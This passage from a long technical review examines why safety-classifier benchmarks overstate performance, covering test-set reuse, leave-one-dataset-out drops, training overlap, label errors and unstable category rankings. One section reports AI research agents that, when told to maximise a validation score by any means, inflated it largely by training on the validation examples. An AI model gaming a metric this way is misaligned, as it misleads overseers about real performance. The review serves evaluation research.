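| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5 | 1 |
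| CoLA (grammar) | 2 | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |

If the 30 versions had been equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would have inflated the score by about two standard errors. The actual inflation was half that or less, as expected when versions share many errors and differ in quality. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and dataset, it was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

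The effect on rankings depended on which designs were tuned on the test set. On RTE, RoBERTa led DeBERTa by 73.6% to 73.1% when both were tuned on the validation set. Tuning only DeBERTa on the test set raised its score to 74.7% and put it first. When both were tuned on the test set, RoBERTa rose to 74.9% and stayed ahead. Overall, 18 of the 40 combinations overtook a rival when they alone were tuned on the test set, but only two did when every design was. Those two swaps were between designs with nearly equal scores, and the top design never changed.

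The gains from choosing models on the test set did not carry over to new data. Fregonara and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues collected. Models chosen on the test set averaged 86.1%, compared with 86.2% for models chosen on the validation set.

Training models directly on RTE's test items raised accuracy from about 68% to nearly 100%, a far larger effect than choosing between models by their test scores had. So if a guard's score falls by 20 points on fresh items from the same source, memorised test items are a much more likely cause than a modest search over settings.

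Random search is a mild form of tuning because it chooses each setting without using earlier results. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) used a more aggressive search on the 22 ADMET leaderboards for predicting drug behaviour. They used the public test sets to choose which molecular features to include in their own model, and then to tune its settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. This substantially inflated the model's scores and lifted it into the top ranks.

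Koleiev and colleagues also tried to reproduce the top three entries on every leaderboard. Of the ten distinct models, only three passed all their checks and matched their published performance. Most failures were unrelated to overfitting. Some models had no available code or would not run, and three had direct or indirect leaks between training and test data. The lead researchers work for a company whose own model appears in the comparison, so they had an interest in finding faults with the others. Even so, the audit shows that a model can rank high for reasons that statistical corrections or a replication of the test set would not reveal.

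### Publishing the best of many private versions

A company can also overfit a leaderboard by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to do this, and counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that the site publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. They also argued that a simulation in the paper treated the best of several versions as if it had only been lucky, when it might be better than the rest. Choosing among 27 versions can help a company find a good model and also inflate that model's measured score.

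On a benchmark with fixed items, choosing the best of several versions inflates the score less when the versions are similar. Suppose a vendor tests 27 versions of a guard, each with a true recall of 80%, on the same 591 unsafe items. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 3.3 points too high on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, which is more realistic for versions of one model, the excess would be about one point.

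Chatbot Arena has an advantage over such a benchmark because users keep voting after a model's release. Luck in the private tests doesn't affect the new votes, so they gradually correct the score. A guard retested on the same 591 items would get the same score every time, and the part due to luck would remain.

### Research agents that tune models

AI agents now make many of the choices that human developers used to make, and they can try hundreds of settings. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu gave eight machine-learning tasks to agents running on Claude. Each agent repeatedly edited its training code, trained a model and received a score on a validation set. The researchers kept a holdout set that the agents never saw.

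Validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight tasks, even after up to several hundred attempts. The researchers asked another agent to summarise each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, or roughly 20 words. A fresh agent with only that summary and the training data came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can't hold much information about particular validation items, so most of the gains must have come from generally good choices. Agents also did as well or better when told only whether each new model had beaten the previous best.

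The same agents overfitted heavily when the researchers gave them full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Of 102 models that set a new best validation score, 38 scored over 10% better on validation data than on the holdout. Many of these gains came from training on the validation examples, which is contamination rather than subtle tuning. Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of the 38 inflated results.

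Hiding the validation set is thus a much better safeguard against overfitting than good intentions. Guard developers often lack this safeguard because anyone can download the labels for XSTest and WildGuardTest. Unless the developer blocks access, an agent told to improve a guard's score on those benchmarks could have the same access as the agents that overfitted. The reassuring results also came from validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, except for one language-modelling task whose validation set was measured in millions of tokens.

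### How far the results apply to guards

Most of these studies used larger test sets than a guard benchmark offers for one harm category, but the results of Fregonara and colleagues can be roughly converted to other test set sizes. On their three two-class datasets, picking the best of 30 versions inflated the score by 0.7 to 1.0 standard errors. For guards with a true recall of 80%, that would be about 2 to 3 points in a category with 173 unsafe items, 1.1 to 1.6 points with 591, and at most 0.3 points with 20,000. It would be about one point for the self-harm category in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, where the leading guards catch about 97% of items. These figures assume that the vendor picks the version with the best recall in that category. Picking by an overall score would inflate each category less.

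Guards may also be more vulnerable to leaderboard overfitting because safe/unsafe labels have only two classes, and in theory overfitting is harder with many classes. Relative to the standard error, inflation was higher on the two-class datasets than on the ten-class ones, as the theory predicts, but the models and tasks also differed, so the number of classes may not be the cause. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a large study of automatic tuning, also found a pattern consistent with the theory.

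The preserved rankings are less reassuring for category winners, because they are based on one overall score per benchmark. Allouah and Duchi warn that experience with single-score leaderboards may not carry over to benchmarks with several criteria. The choice of criteria can also change the winner without any overfitting. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked 55 language models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight. Six different models came first on at least one set.

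Rankings are also most reliable when everyone tunes to the test set to the same extent, and guard vendors probably don't. One vendor may check every version against WildGuardTest while another runs it once before release. A developer couldn't see this difference in the published scores, but the comparison would resemble the experiment in which only one design was tuned on the test set and often overtook a rival.

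The ImageNet results suggest that test set reuse may not be the largest problem. Small changes in how researchers selected images changed accuracy by 14 points, although people generally agree on what an aeroplane or a dog looks like. People agree much less on which prompts are harmful, as the modest agreement between WildGuardTest's annotators shows. A guard could therefore lose many points on a careful copy of its benchmark even if its vendor had never looked at the original.

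## How safety classifiers score on datasets they were not trained on

Datasets of unsafe prompts differ in format, topic and labelling rules, so a classifier trained on one may do badly on another. This weakness may not show up in benchmark scores, because many guard models train on data from the same collections that supply the test items. Researchers can expose it by retraining a classifier without one of those collections and testing it on the collection left out.

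### Testing on a dataset left out of training

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that detect attacks on AI systems, using datasets the classifiers were not trained on. The attacks included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them unsafe.

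The classifiers were linear probes. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model, recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate safe from unsafe prompts.

Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets, splits the items into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The training data therefore nearly always include many items from the same dataset as the test item. Leave-one-dataset-out testing excludes those items from training.

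1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Score every item in the missing dataset.
4. Repeat for each dataset and pool the results.

Fomin merged two datasets that used the same password-extraction task, so there were 17 rounds. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

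| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama, the classifier put 0.4% of safe–unsafe pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 8.8% when it had not trained on the dataset. With 105,000 items, that difference is too large to be sampling luck. Six of the datasets have official test splits, but these did not reveal the problem either. On them, the classifier put 0.3% of pairs in the wrong order (an AUC of 0.997).

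The next table, again for Llama, compares accuracy on the six official test splits with accuracy when each dataset was left out of training entirely. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Dataset | Unsafe items | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
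| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron is a collection of ordinary business emails, all labelled safe, so every error on it is a false positive. The false positive rate was 0.8% when the classifier had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. A company that used such a classifier to screen the input to an email assistant could get many more false positives than it would expect from the test split results.

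The size of the drop is hard to predict. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the output of software tools, recall was 98.9% with Llama and zero with the smaller Qwen model.

The dataset left out of training stands in for live traffic, so the drop in score corresponds to B − D, the effect of moving to a different population, and not to luck with particular test items.

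### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Fomin's proposed explanation is that classifiers learn to recognise where an item came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only unsafe items and five contain only safe ones. These 11 datasets hold 61% of all items. A classifier that recognised an Enron email by its layout could label it safe without assessing whether its content is harmful.

To check whether datasets are that easy to recognise, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset each item came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets, when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many parts that are easier to interpret. With the raw activations used for the main results, it was right 89.1% of the time.

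Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop. Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets that each had a substantial share of both safe and unsafe items, and accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average when the dataset was left out of training. Recognising that an item comes from a mixed dataset doesn't reveal its label, but a classifier can still learn how that dataset's annotators separated safe from unsafe items or which topics tend to be unsafe in it.

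Fomin also looked for individual features that work as shortcuts. If a feature has weight w in the classifier trained on everything and weight w₍₋ᵢ₎ in the one trained without dataset i, its retention is

r = minᵢ (w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w).

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. A retention near zero means its weight came mostly from one dataset, and a negative retention means its effect reverses without that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama classifier (28%) were shortcuts, but the share ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

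### Why the cause remains uncertain

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUC on the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the shortcuts should have shrunk the gap if they caused it, so Fomin does not claim that they did.

In a broader intervention, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. This lowered accuracy on datasets left out of training by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Fomin thinks information about a text's source partly overlaps with information about its safety, so removing the first damages the second. The effects on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

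Some of the drop could also come from attack types missing from the training data. When Fomin left out whole attack categories instead of single datasets, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the classifier could no longer learn about HarmBench's requests from AdvBench's. Training on related datasets clearly helps, so accuracy should drop more on a dataset unlike any in the training data.

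The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets left out of training to 0.73 on another, so no single threshold suited them all. This variation could also lower the pooled AUC, which compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers.

These results come from probes that take minutes to train, and released guards may generalise better or worse. With both thresholds set for a 3% false positive rate on safe datasets, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the harmful requests and Fomin's probe caught 63.9%. On jailbreaks, Llama Guard caught 28.9% and the probe caught 55.6%. Neither comparison measures how much Llama Guard's own performance changes on datasets it was not trained on, because Fomin did not retrain it without one of its sources.

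Fomin notes that the test understates the deployment gap when the datasets share methods, and that it can err in either direction when they do not resemble production traffic. The test also does not measure how well a classifier resists attackers who adapt to it.

### Which released guards trained on benchmark data

A developer who can't retrain a released guard can still check whether it was trained on the training split of a dataset that a leaderboard uses for testing. Rao and colleagues document this for WildGuard and list MD-Judge's training data as unreleased. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) describes how BeaverDam, an older guard, was trained, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for Roblox Guard. The other rows come from the vendors' documents.

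| Guard | Documented training data | Scored on a test split of the same data? |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix training split | Yes, WildGuardTest |
| BeaverDam | BeaverTails training split | Yes, BeaverTails |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Training queries from Aegis, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix | Yes, all three |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis 2.0 labels and a topic-following dataset | Not in the Artificial Analysis ranking |
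| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million samples, with no public dataset named | Unclear |
| MD-Judge | Unreleased | Unclear |

Training a guard on one split of a dataset and testing it on another is normal practice, and it is not contamination as long as the splits stay separate. But the score measures performance on familiar data. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained experimental guards at NVIDIA on WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0, and they describe the test splits of those datasets as "in-domain".

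Identifying the training data for NVIDIA's released guards requires comparing several documents. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* (2025) says the 4B guard learned from explanations that another model wrote for the labels in "Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2". NVIDIA's model page, *nemotron 3 content safety* (2026), links that name to Aegis 2.0. The same page lists WildGuardMix and XSTest among its references but doesn't separate training data from test data. Artificial Analysis ranks Nemotron 3 on WildGuardTest and XSTest, and the list doesn't show whether the model was trained on data from either source.

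Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that the training data include human-labelled and synthetic examples, and that the synthetic prompts were developed from seed prompts, but it does not say where the seeds came from. The guard's test sets include ToxicChat, Aegis, BeaverTails and WildGuardTest, so some overlap between training and test data is possible but undocumented.

Qwen3Guard's headline average is higher than the guard would score in either of its two modes alone. The guard can label an item "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. For each benchmark, the Qwen team took the better of the two modes' scores, then averaged those scores, and disclosed this below the results. The 8B version's average F1 on seven sets of English prompts is 90.0 by this method. It would be 86.2 in strict mode throughout or 86.3 in loose mode, both below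 the best competing guard's 87.0. A developer could choose the better mode for a product, but would need labelled examples from that product to know which it was.

The missing information about MD-Judge affects how to interpret its first place on health misinformation in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. Most of the items in that category probably came from BeaverTails, because the other sources were either very small or about toxic language. If MD-Judge trained on BeaverTails, its lead could partly reflect familiarity with that source.

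### How much familiar training data can help

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard several times, each time leaving out one part of its training data. Their method is similar to Fomin's, but they used a released guard model.

When 1,888 prompts written by real chatbot users, about 2% of the training set, were removed, WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. ToxicChat also consists of real users' prompts. WildGuard's F1 for prompts on WildGuardTest barely changed, from 88.9 to 88.7, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have missed the weakness on real users' prompts.

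Removing training data from the same source as WildGuardTest had mixed effects. Removing the synthetic jailbreaks lowered F1 by 4.5 points on WildGuardTest and by an average of 1.5 points on five other prompt benchmarks. Without the plain synthetic prompts, F1 on WildGuardTest rose by 0.9 points, while the average on the other benchmarks fell by 2.5. Training on data from a benchmark's own source therefore does not always raise the score on that benchmark, perhaps because the model can learn the same patterns from the remaining data.

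Comparisons between guards are harder to interpret because the guards differ in much more than their training data. When Rao and colleagues tested how well guards classify responses, BeaverDam had the highest F1 on BeaverTails, at 89.9, but scored only 58.4 on HarmBench, where the best guard reached 87.0. This gap is consistent with BeaverDam having an advantage on familiar data. But WildGuard scored 75.4 for responses on its own test split, slightly below MD-Judge's 76.8.

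### Copied items and shared sources

Copied test items inflate S − B, while a shared source raises B itself, even for a guard that never trained on the benchmark's training split.

*ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard for specialised domains, uses numerical representations of text to measure how much its prompts overlap in meaning with those in other safety datasets. The overlap was 18.6% with BeaverTails and 5.1% with WildGuardMix. The paper attributes the higher figure to HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that both its dataset and BeaverTails draw on. WildGuard's training data also include prompts from HH-RLHF.

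Training data can also imitate a benchmark's design. For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write safe prompts that look unsafe, based on the ten kinds of misleading wording in XSTest. This could raise WildGuard's score on XSTest even if no items were copied. WildGuard's training data are therefore related to all three test sets in the Artificial Analysis ranking. They share a source with WildGuardTest, some of them follow XSTest's design, and, like ToxicChat, they include real chatbot prompts. Artificial Analysis does not mention these connections in its ranking.

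*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tried to measure how scores are affected when training and test data share a source. The paper's detector was trained on WildGuardMix, and one of its test sets, WildJailbreak, draws on the same collection of real conversations. The researchers selected WildJailbreak prompts that had little wording in common with the training data and contained types of attack absent from it. F1 fell by 2 to 3 points for every method, including guards that, according to the paper, had no overlap with WildGuardMix. The selected prompts may therefore have been harder, so the drop does not isolate the benefit from overlap.

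Official test items can end up in a detector's training data when researchers redraw a dataset's splits. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) pooled the official training and test items of WildGuardMix, sampled 60,000 and divided them into new splits, and did the same with BeaverTails. It kept its own test items out of training, but if someone later scored the detector on the official WildGuardTest, it might already have trained on some of the items.

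Documentation rarely distinguishes training on a benchmark's official training split from training on its test items. In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, for example, Mozilla.ai's yes-or-no field for training overlap does not separate the two.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) follows a more informative practice: it keeps the official splits separate and also tests on datasets that were not used in training. A low score on an unfamiliar dataset still does not prove that scores on familiar ones were contaminated. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that ten guards scored lower on newly written prompts than on public ones, by 57 points for the top-ranked guard and 6.5 for another. But the new set had only 145 items, almost all unsafe, and differed from the public sets in difficulty, so contamination is not the only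 possible explanation for the gap.

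## Whether a category's top guard stays on top under other data and labels

Choosing a guard model for each harm category makes sense only if the guard that leads a category on one benchmark also leads on threats that other people collected and labelled. Guards do have different strengths across subjects, but the top guard in a category can lose its place when the data, labels or scoring rules change.

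### Guards differ by subject

The best case for choosing a guard by subject comes from *POLY-GUARD*, in which Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guards on their PolyGuard benchmark. To build it, they collected more than 150 safety policies, used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from them, and prompted uncensored language models to write examples that break each rule, along with safe examples on the same topics. The table shows the highest-scoring guards. LLM Guard is GPT-4o used as a guard, and the GDPR is the EU's data protection law.

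| Data | Highest F1 | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, messaging | LLM Guard (76.8) | WildGuard (85.1) |
| Social media, communities | LLM Guard (75.7) | WildGuard (88.3) |
| Social media, streaming | LLM Guard (79.2) | WildGuard (87.8) |
| Regulation, EU AI Act | Granite Guardian 3B (67.9) | Granite Guardian 3B (79.3) |
| Regulation, GDPR | MD-Judge 2 (81.7) | WildGuard (90.2) |
| Human resources, service companies | Granite Guardian 5B (84.6) | Granite Guardian 3B (89.1) |
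| Human resources, customer-facing companies | Granite Guardian 5B (81.6) | Granite Guardian 3B (87.3) |
| Finance | Granite Guardian 3B (90.4) | Granite Guardian 3B (86.0) |
| Law | Granite Guardian 3B (80.2) | Llama Guard 2 (86.6) |
| Education | Granite Guardian 3B (80.0) | Granite Guardian 3B (84.4) |
| Code | Granite Guardian 5B (64.0) | Aegis Defensive (56.1) |
| Cybersecurity | MD-Judge 2 (89.1) | LLM Guard (90.2) |

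Kang and colleagues found that guards perform consistently across the parts of one domain. LLM Guard has the highest F1 in all three parts of social media, and Granite Guardian 5B has the highest in both parts of human resources. They take this as a sign that guards are not merely overfitting to narrow categories. Regulation is less consistent, with LLM Guard's F1 at 50.8 on the AI Act and 74.5 on the GDPR, and a different guard winning each part. All the data come from the same process, so these results don't show whether a winner would keep its lead on items that someone else wrote and labelled.

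The benefit of specialisation is also fairly small. Using the guard with the highest F1 in each of the 12 rows would give an average F1 of 79.3, while Granite Guardian 3B alone averages 76.5. Luck probably accounts for some of the 2.8-point gain, and a real product would also have to send each prompt to the right guard.

The top guard also depends on the metric, since the guard with the highest F1 also has the highest recall in only three rows. F1 can also make weak guards look respectable on this benchmark. About half the items are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.67, which is higher than any guard scored on code. Llama Guard 3 1B has a recall of 44% to 53% in every row, and its F1 implies a precision of about 50%, so it does about as well as random guessing. Kang and colleagues nevertheless cite its lead over the 8B version, 0.485 to 0.423 in average F1, as evidence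 that larger guards are not always better.

They also report that the standard deviation of F1 across risk categories is usually more than 10 points. On rules from Instagram, guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. This gap shows that some categories are harder than others, but the same guard could still lead in both categories.

A new version of a guard can do worse in a category where the previous version was strong. Average F1 on the Instagram rules rose from 0.294 for Llama Guard 1 to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4, but the hate speech score fell from 0.777 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.734 for Llama Guard 4.

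Attacks can change the order much more. Kang and colleagues took unsafe items that five leading guards had all caught and added text designed to get past the guards. Granite Guardian 5B, which had the highest F1 in the human resources domain, then missed 99.3% of the items in that domain, while WildGuard missed 34.7%.

### How guards rank on different sources

Harsh and colleagues drew their test items from several sources, so their results show whether a guard's rank depends on the source. The table gives recall on three sources for six of their 14 guards, with each guard's rank in brackets.

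| Guard | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 80.1% (1st) | 94.8% (1st) | 54.5% (11th) |
| Nemotron Safety | 73.0% (2nd) | 88.3% (4th) | 100% (joint 1st) |
| EthicalEye | 71.5% (3rd) | 30.8% (13th) | 23.4% (13th) |
| WildGuard | 66.6% (4th) | 93.1% (3rd) | 100% (joint 1st) |
| MD-Judge | 62.2% (6th) | 94.2% (2nd) | 100% (joint 1st) |
| PoliteGuard | 61.3% (7th) | 52.5% (11th) | 29.9% (12th) |

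EthicalEye won the harassment and profanity categories but ranks second to last on BeaverTails. This is possible because RealToxicityPrompts supplied most of the profanity items and, apparently, most of the harassment items. MD-Judge won the self-harm, violence and health categories, and BeaverTails supplied all the self-harm items and, it seems, most of the violence and health items. Differences between categories in this comparison therefore partly reflect differences between sources. A developer who picked EthicalEye to catch harassment in chatbot conversations would be relying on results from passages of web text.

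Threats, like harassment items, came mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, but EthicalEye caught only 44% of the threats, compared with 90% of the harassment items, so the source of the text doesn't fully explain the results. EthicalEye seems good at detecting abusive language and much worse at detecting threats, even within similar text.

Harsh and colleagues say that the guards' rankings are consistent across sources, which is broadly true of the 11 guards built on generative language models. Their ranks on RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails have a correlation of 0.94, although MD-Judge moves from fifth to second. For all 14 guards, the correlation is only 0.65, mostly because of EthicalEye.

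The comparison also groups BeaverTails with StrongREJECT and HarmBench. BeaverTails makes up 98% of that group, so the combined score hides Qwen Guard's poor result on StrongREJECT, where it missed 70 of 154 harmful requests and five other guards missed none. That gap is far too large to be due to chance.

### When the labels come from another classifier

Perspective API, an automated tool, produced the RealToxicityPrompts labels. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) describes its toxicity classifier, which Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed in 2017 to predict how likely people are to see a comment as toxic. The model card says the classifier is not intended for fully automated moderation.

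Each passage in RealToxicityPrompts has a prompt and a continuation. Harsh and colleagues turned Perspective's scores into labels as follows.

1. Average the scores of the prompt and the continuation on each of seven dimensions, such as threats or profanity.
2. Take the highest of the seven averages.
3. Label the item unsafe if that number is above 0.5.

A harmless prompt can therefore receive an unsafe label. If the prompt scores 0.2 for threats and its continuation scores 0.9, the average is 0.55. The researchers say they evaluated only prompts, so a guard that correctly passed this prompt would get a miss on the benchmark.

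When a benchmark's labels come from Perspective, recall measures agreement with Perspective. A guard trained on similar comments with similar labels could therefore rank first in a category partly because it makes the same mistakes as Perspective.

EthicalEye may be such a guard, but the evidence is indirect. AutopilotAI's *EthicalEye* page describes a classifier built on the language model XLM-RoBERTa and names Jayveersinh Raj as a contributor. In *Cross Lingual Zero Shot Transfer*, Raj, Shevchenko and Pavlenko describe training a related classifier on more than 150,000 English comments from Jigsaw. These are probably the 160,000 Wikipedia discussion-page comments that, according to *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), Jigsaw released with toxicity labels from crowd workers. EthicalEye may have been trained on the same comments, but none of these sources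 confirms it.

The published scores allow a rough check of whether EthicalEye is unusually close to Perspective. If it were, its recall should rise more steeply than other guards' as Perspective's score rises. With the results combined by source and by threshold, EthicalEye caught 58% of the passages scoring above 0.3 and 79% of those above 0.7. Qwen Guard caught 67% and 89%, an almost identical rise.

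Nemotron Safety also agreed with Perspective better than EthicalEye did on this source as a whole. It caught slightly more of the unsafe passages and wrongly flagged 31% of the safe ones, compared with 36% for EthicalEye. These percentages are derived from the published precision and recall. The confusion matrices in the same paper give higher percentages for every guard except Qwen Guard, including 48% for EthicalEye. Either figure for EthicalEye is too high for it to be a close copy of Perspective, although the two might still treat harassment and profanity similarly.

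### Moving the line between safe and unsafe

Many of the RealToxicityPrompts labels depend on the exact threshold between safe and unsafe. About 37,500 of the 67,521 passages (56%) score between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would change 57% of the unsafe labels to safe.

Harsh and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and concluded that rankings are stable. When guards are ranked by recall on the whole benchmark, the top three keep their order, except that Nemotron Safety and WildGuard tie at 0.7. PoliteGuard, however, falls from fourth at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7.

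Even the top F1 rank changes with the threshold for labeling an item unsafe. Qwen Guard is first at 0.3, second at 0.5 and tenth at 0.7, where Granite Guardian leads. This is partly because raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the share of items labeled unsafe from 91% to 24%, which lowers F1 most for guards that flag many safe items. Qwen Guard's rank therefore depends on both the metric and the threshold, which the researchers chose as a midpoint.

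### Qwen Guard's "controversial" label

Harsh and colleagues counted the items that Qwen Guard labelled "controversial" as unsafe. They also published the results of counting them as safe.

| | "Controversial" counts as safe | "Controversial" counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.75% | 83.97% |
| Precision | 89.12% | 68.79% |
| F1 | 61.33% | 75.63% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 46% |
| Rank by recall, of 14 guards | 10th | 1st |
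| Rank by F1, of 14 guards | 8th | 2nd |

The false positive rates in the table follow from the precision and recall. Both columns score the same answers from the same model, but one scoring choice changes its rank by nine places. Recall is measured on 43,393 unsafe items, so chance has almost no effect on it.

Harsh and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a production system has to either block or allow each item, and that missing harmful content is worse than blocking safe content. That may be right for some products, but a chatbot that blocked 46% of harmless messages would be close to unusable. A developer who let controversial messages through to avoid this would get the 46.75% recall. On this data, Qwen Guard would still catch more unsafe items than ShieldGemma or Llama Guard, and it would have a lower false positive rate than either, which a ranking by recall alone doesn't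 show.

Whether controversial items count as unsafe probably also decides which guard wins a category. Qwen Guard won hate speech, sexual content and threats by 5 to 8 points when those items counted as unsafe. Its overall recall falls by 37 points when they count as safe, so it would very likely lose most or all of those categories.

Other rankings also depend on whether "controversial" is counted as safe or unsafe. Artificial Analysis converted every guard's answer to one of those two labels, but did not specify in its description of the method how it counted "controversial".

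### Label errors and narrow leads

Human labels also contain errors, which may outnumber the items that separate the top two guards. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that crowd workers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe. That figure comes from the larger version of the dataset, in which each item has 3.34 labels on average. In the smaller version, which has 30,207 items, only one worker labelled each item. Harsh and colleagues started from 27,186 BeaverTails items, which is 90% of 30,207, so they probably used the training portion of the smaller version.

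A simple model turns the agreement rate into an error rate. Suppose each worker gives the correct label with probability a, and workers make errors independently. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.8168,

which gives a = 0.90. About 10% of single labels would then be wrong. In the smaller version, workers labelled 57% of the items unsafe, and under this model about 7% of those would actually be safe.

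If that rate held in every category, about 13 of the 173 self-harm items and 43 of the 591 health items would be mislabelled. MD-Judge leads Qwen Guard by 3 items on self-harm and 20 on health. A perfect guard would judge the 13 mislabelled self-harm items safe and score 92.5%, behind seven of the 14 guards. The true error rate for self-harm may well be lower, since such content is often explicit, but two or three wrong labels could be enough to change which of the two guards ranks higher.

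Wrong labels do not affect all guards equally. Let e be the share of "unsafe" items that are actually safe, R a guard's recall on the truly unsafe items, and F the share of the mislabelled items that it flags. Its measured recall is

(1 − e) × R + e × F.

A guard that flags too much has a high F, so it gains from the errors. If two guards were equally good and e were 7.3%, a 47-point difference in F would produce the whole 3.4-point lead in health. In violence, where MD-Judge leads by 0.9 points, a 12-point difference would be enough.

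This explanation is unlikely for health. Qwen Guard flags 46% of the safe RealToxicityPrompts passages, while MD-Judge flags about 31%. If the same pattern holds for mislabelled health items, the labelling errors favour Qwen Guard, and MD-Judge's true lead is larger than the measured one.

Some labels differ because they follow different criteria, not because they are errors. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) relabelled BeaverTails and two other datasets because its criteria for harm differed from theirs. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), which introduced the guard DuoGuard, also trained on BeaverTails, but treated a prompt as unsafe if any one of its labels was unsafe. If three workers each independently flag a safe prompt by mistake 10% of the time, this rule labels it unsafe 27% of the time, compared with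 3% under a majority vote.

A shared written policy may reduce disagreement between annotators. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled responses to jailbreak attacks using one published safety policy and agreed with a kappa of 0.79. The annotators of WildGuardTest's prompts reached 0.55, though the two sets of items also differ in other ways.

### The same guards on GuardBench and newer rankings

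Eleven guards appear both on the GuardBench leaderboard and in PolyGuard. The table compares their F1 on GuardBench's English prompts with their average over PolyGuard's 12 sets of scores. The comparison assumes that PolyGuard's Granite models are version 3.2, the only version on the leaderboard in those sizes, and that MD-Judge 1 is the leaderboard's version 0.1.

| Guard | GuardBench, English prompts | PolyGuard, average |
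|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 5B | 88.0 | 74.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86.5 | 76.5 |
| MD-Judge 1 | 86.1 | 3.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 85.0 | 70.7 |
| Aegis Permissive | 84.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 44.1 |
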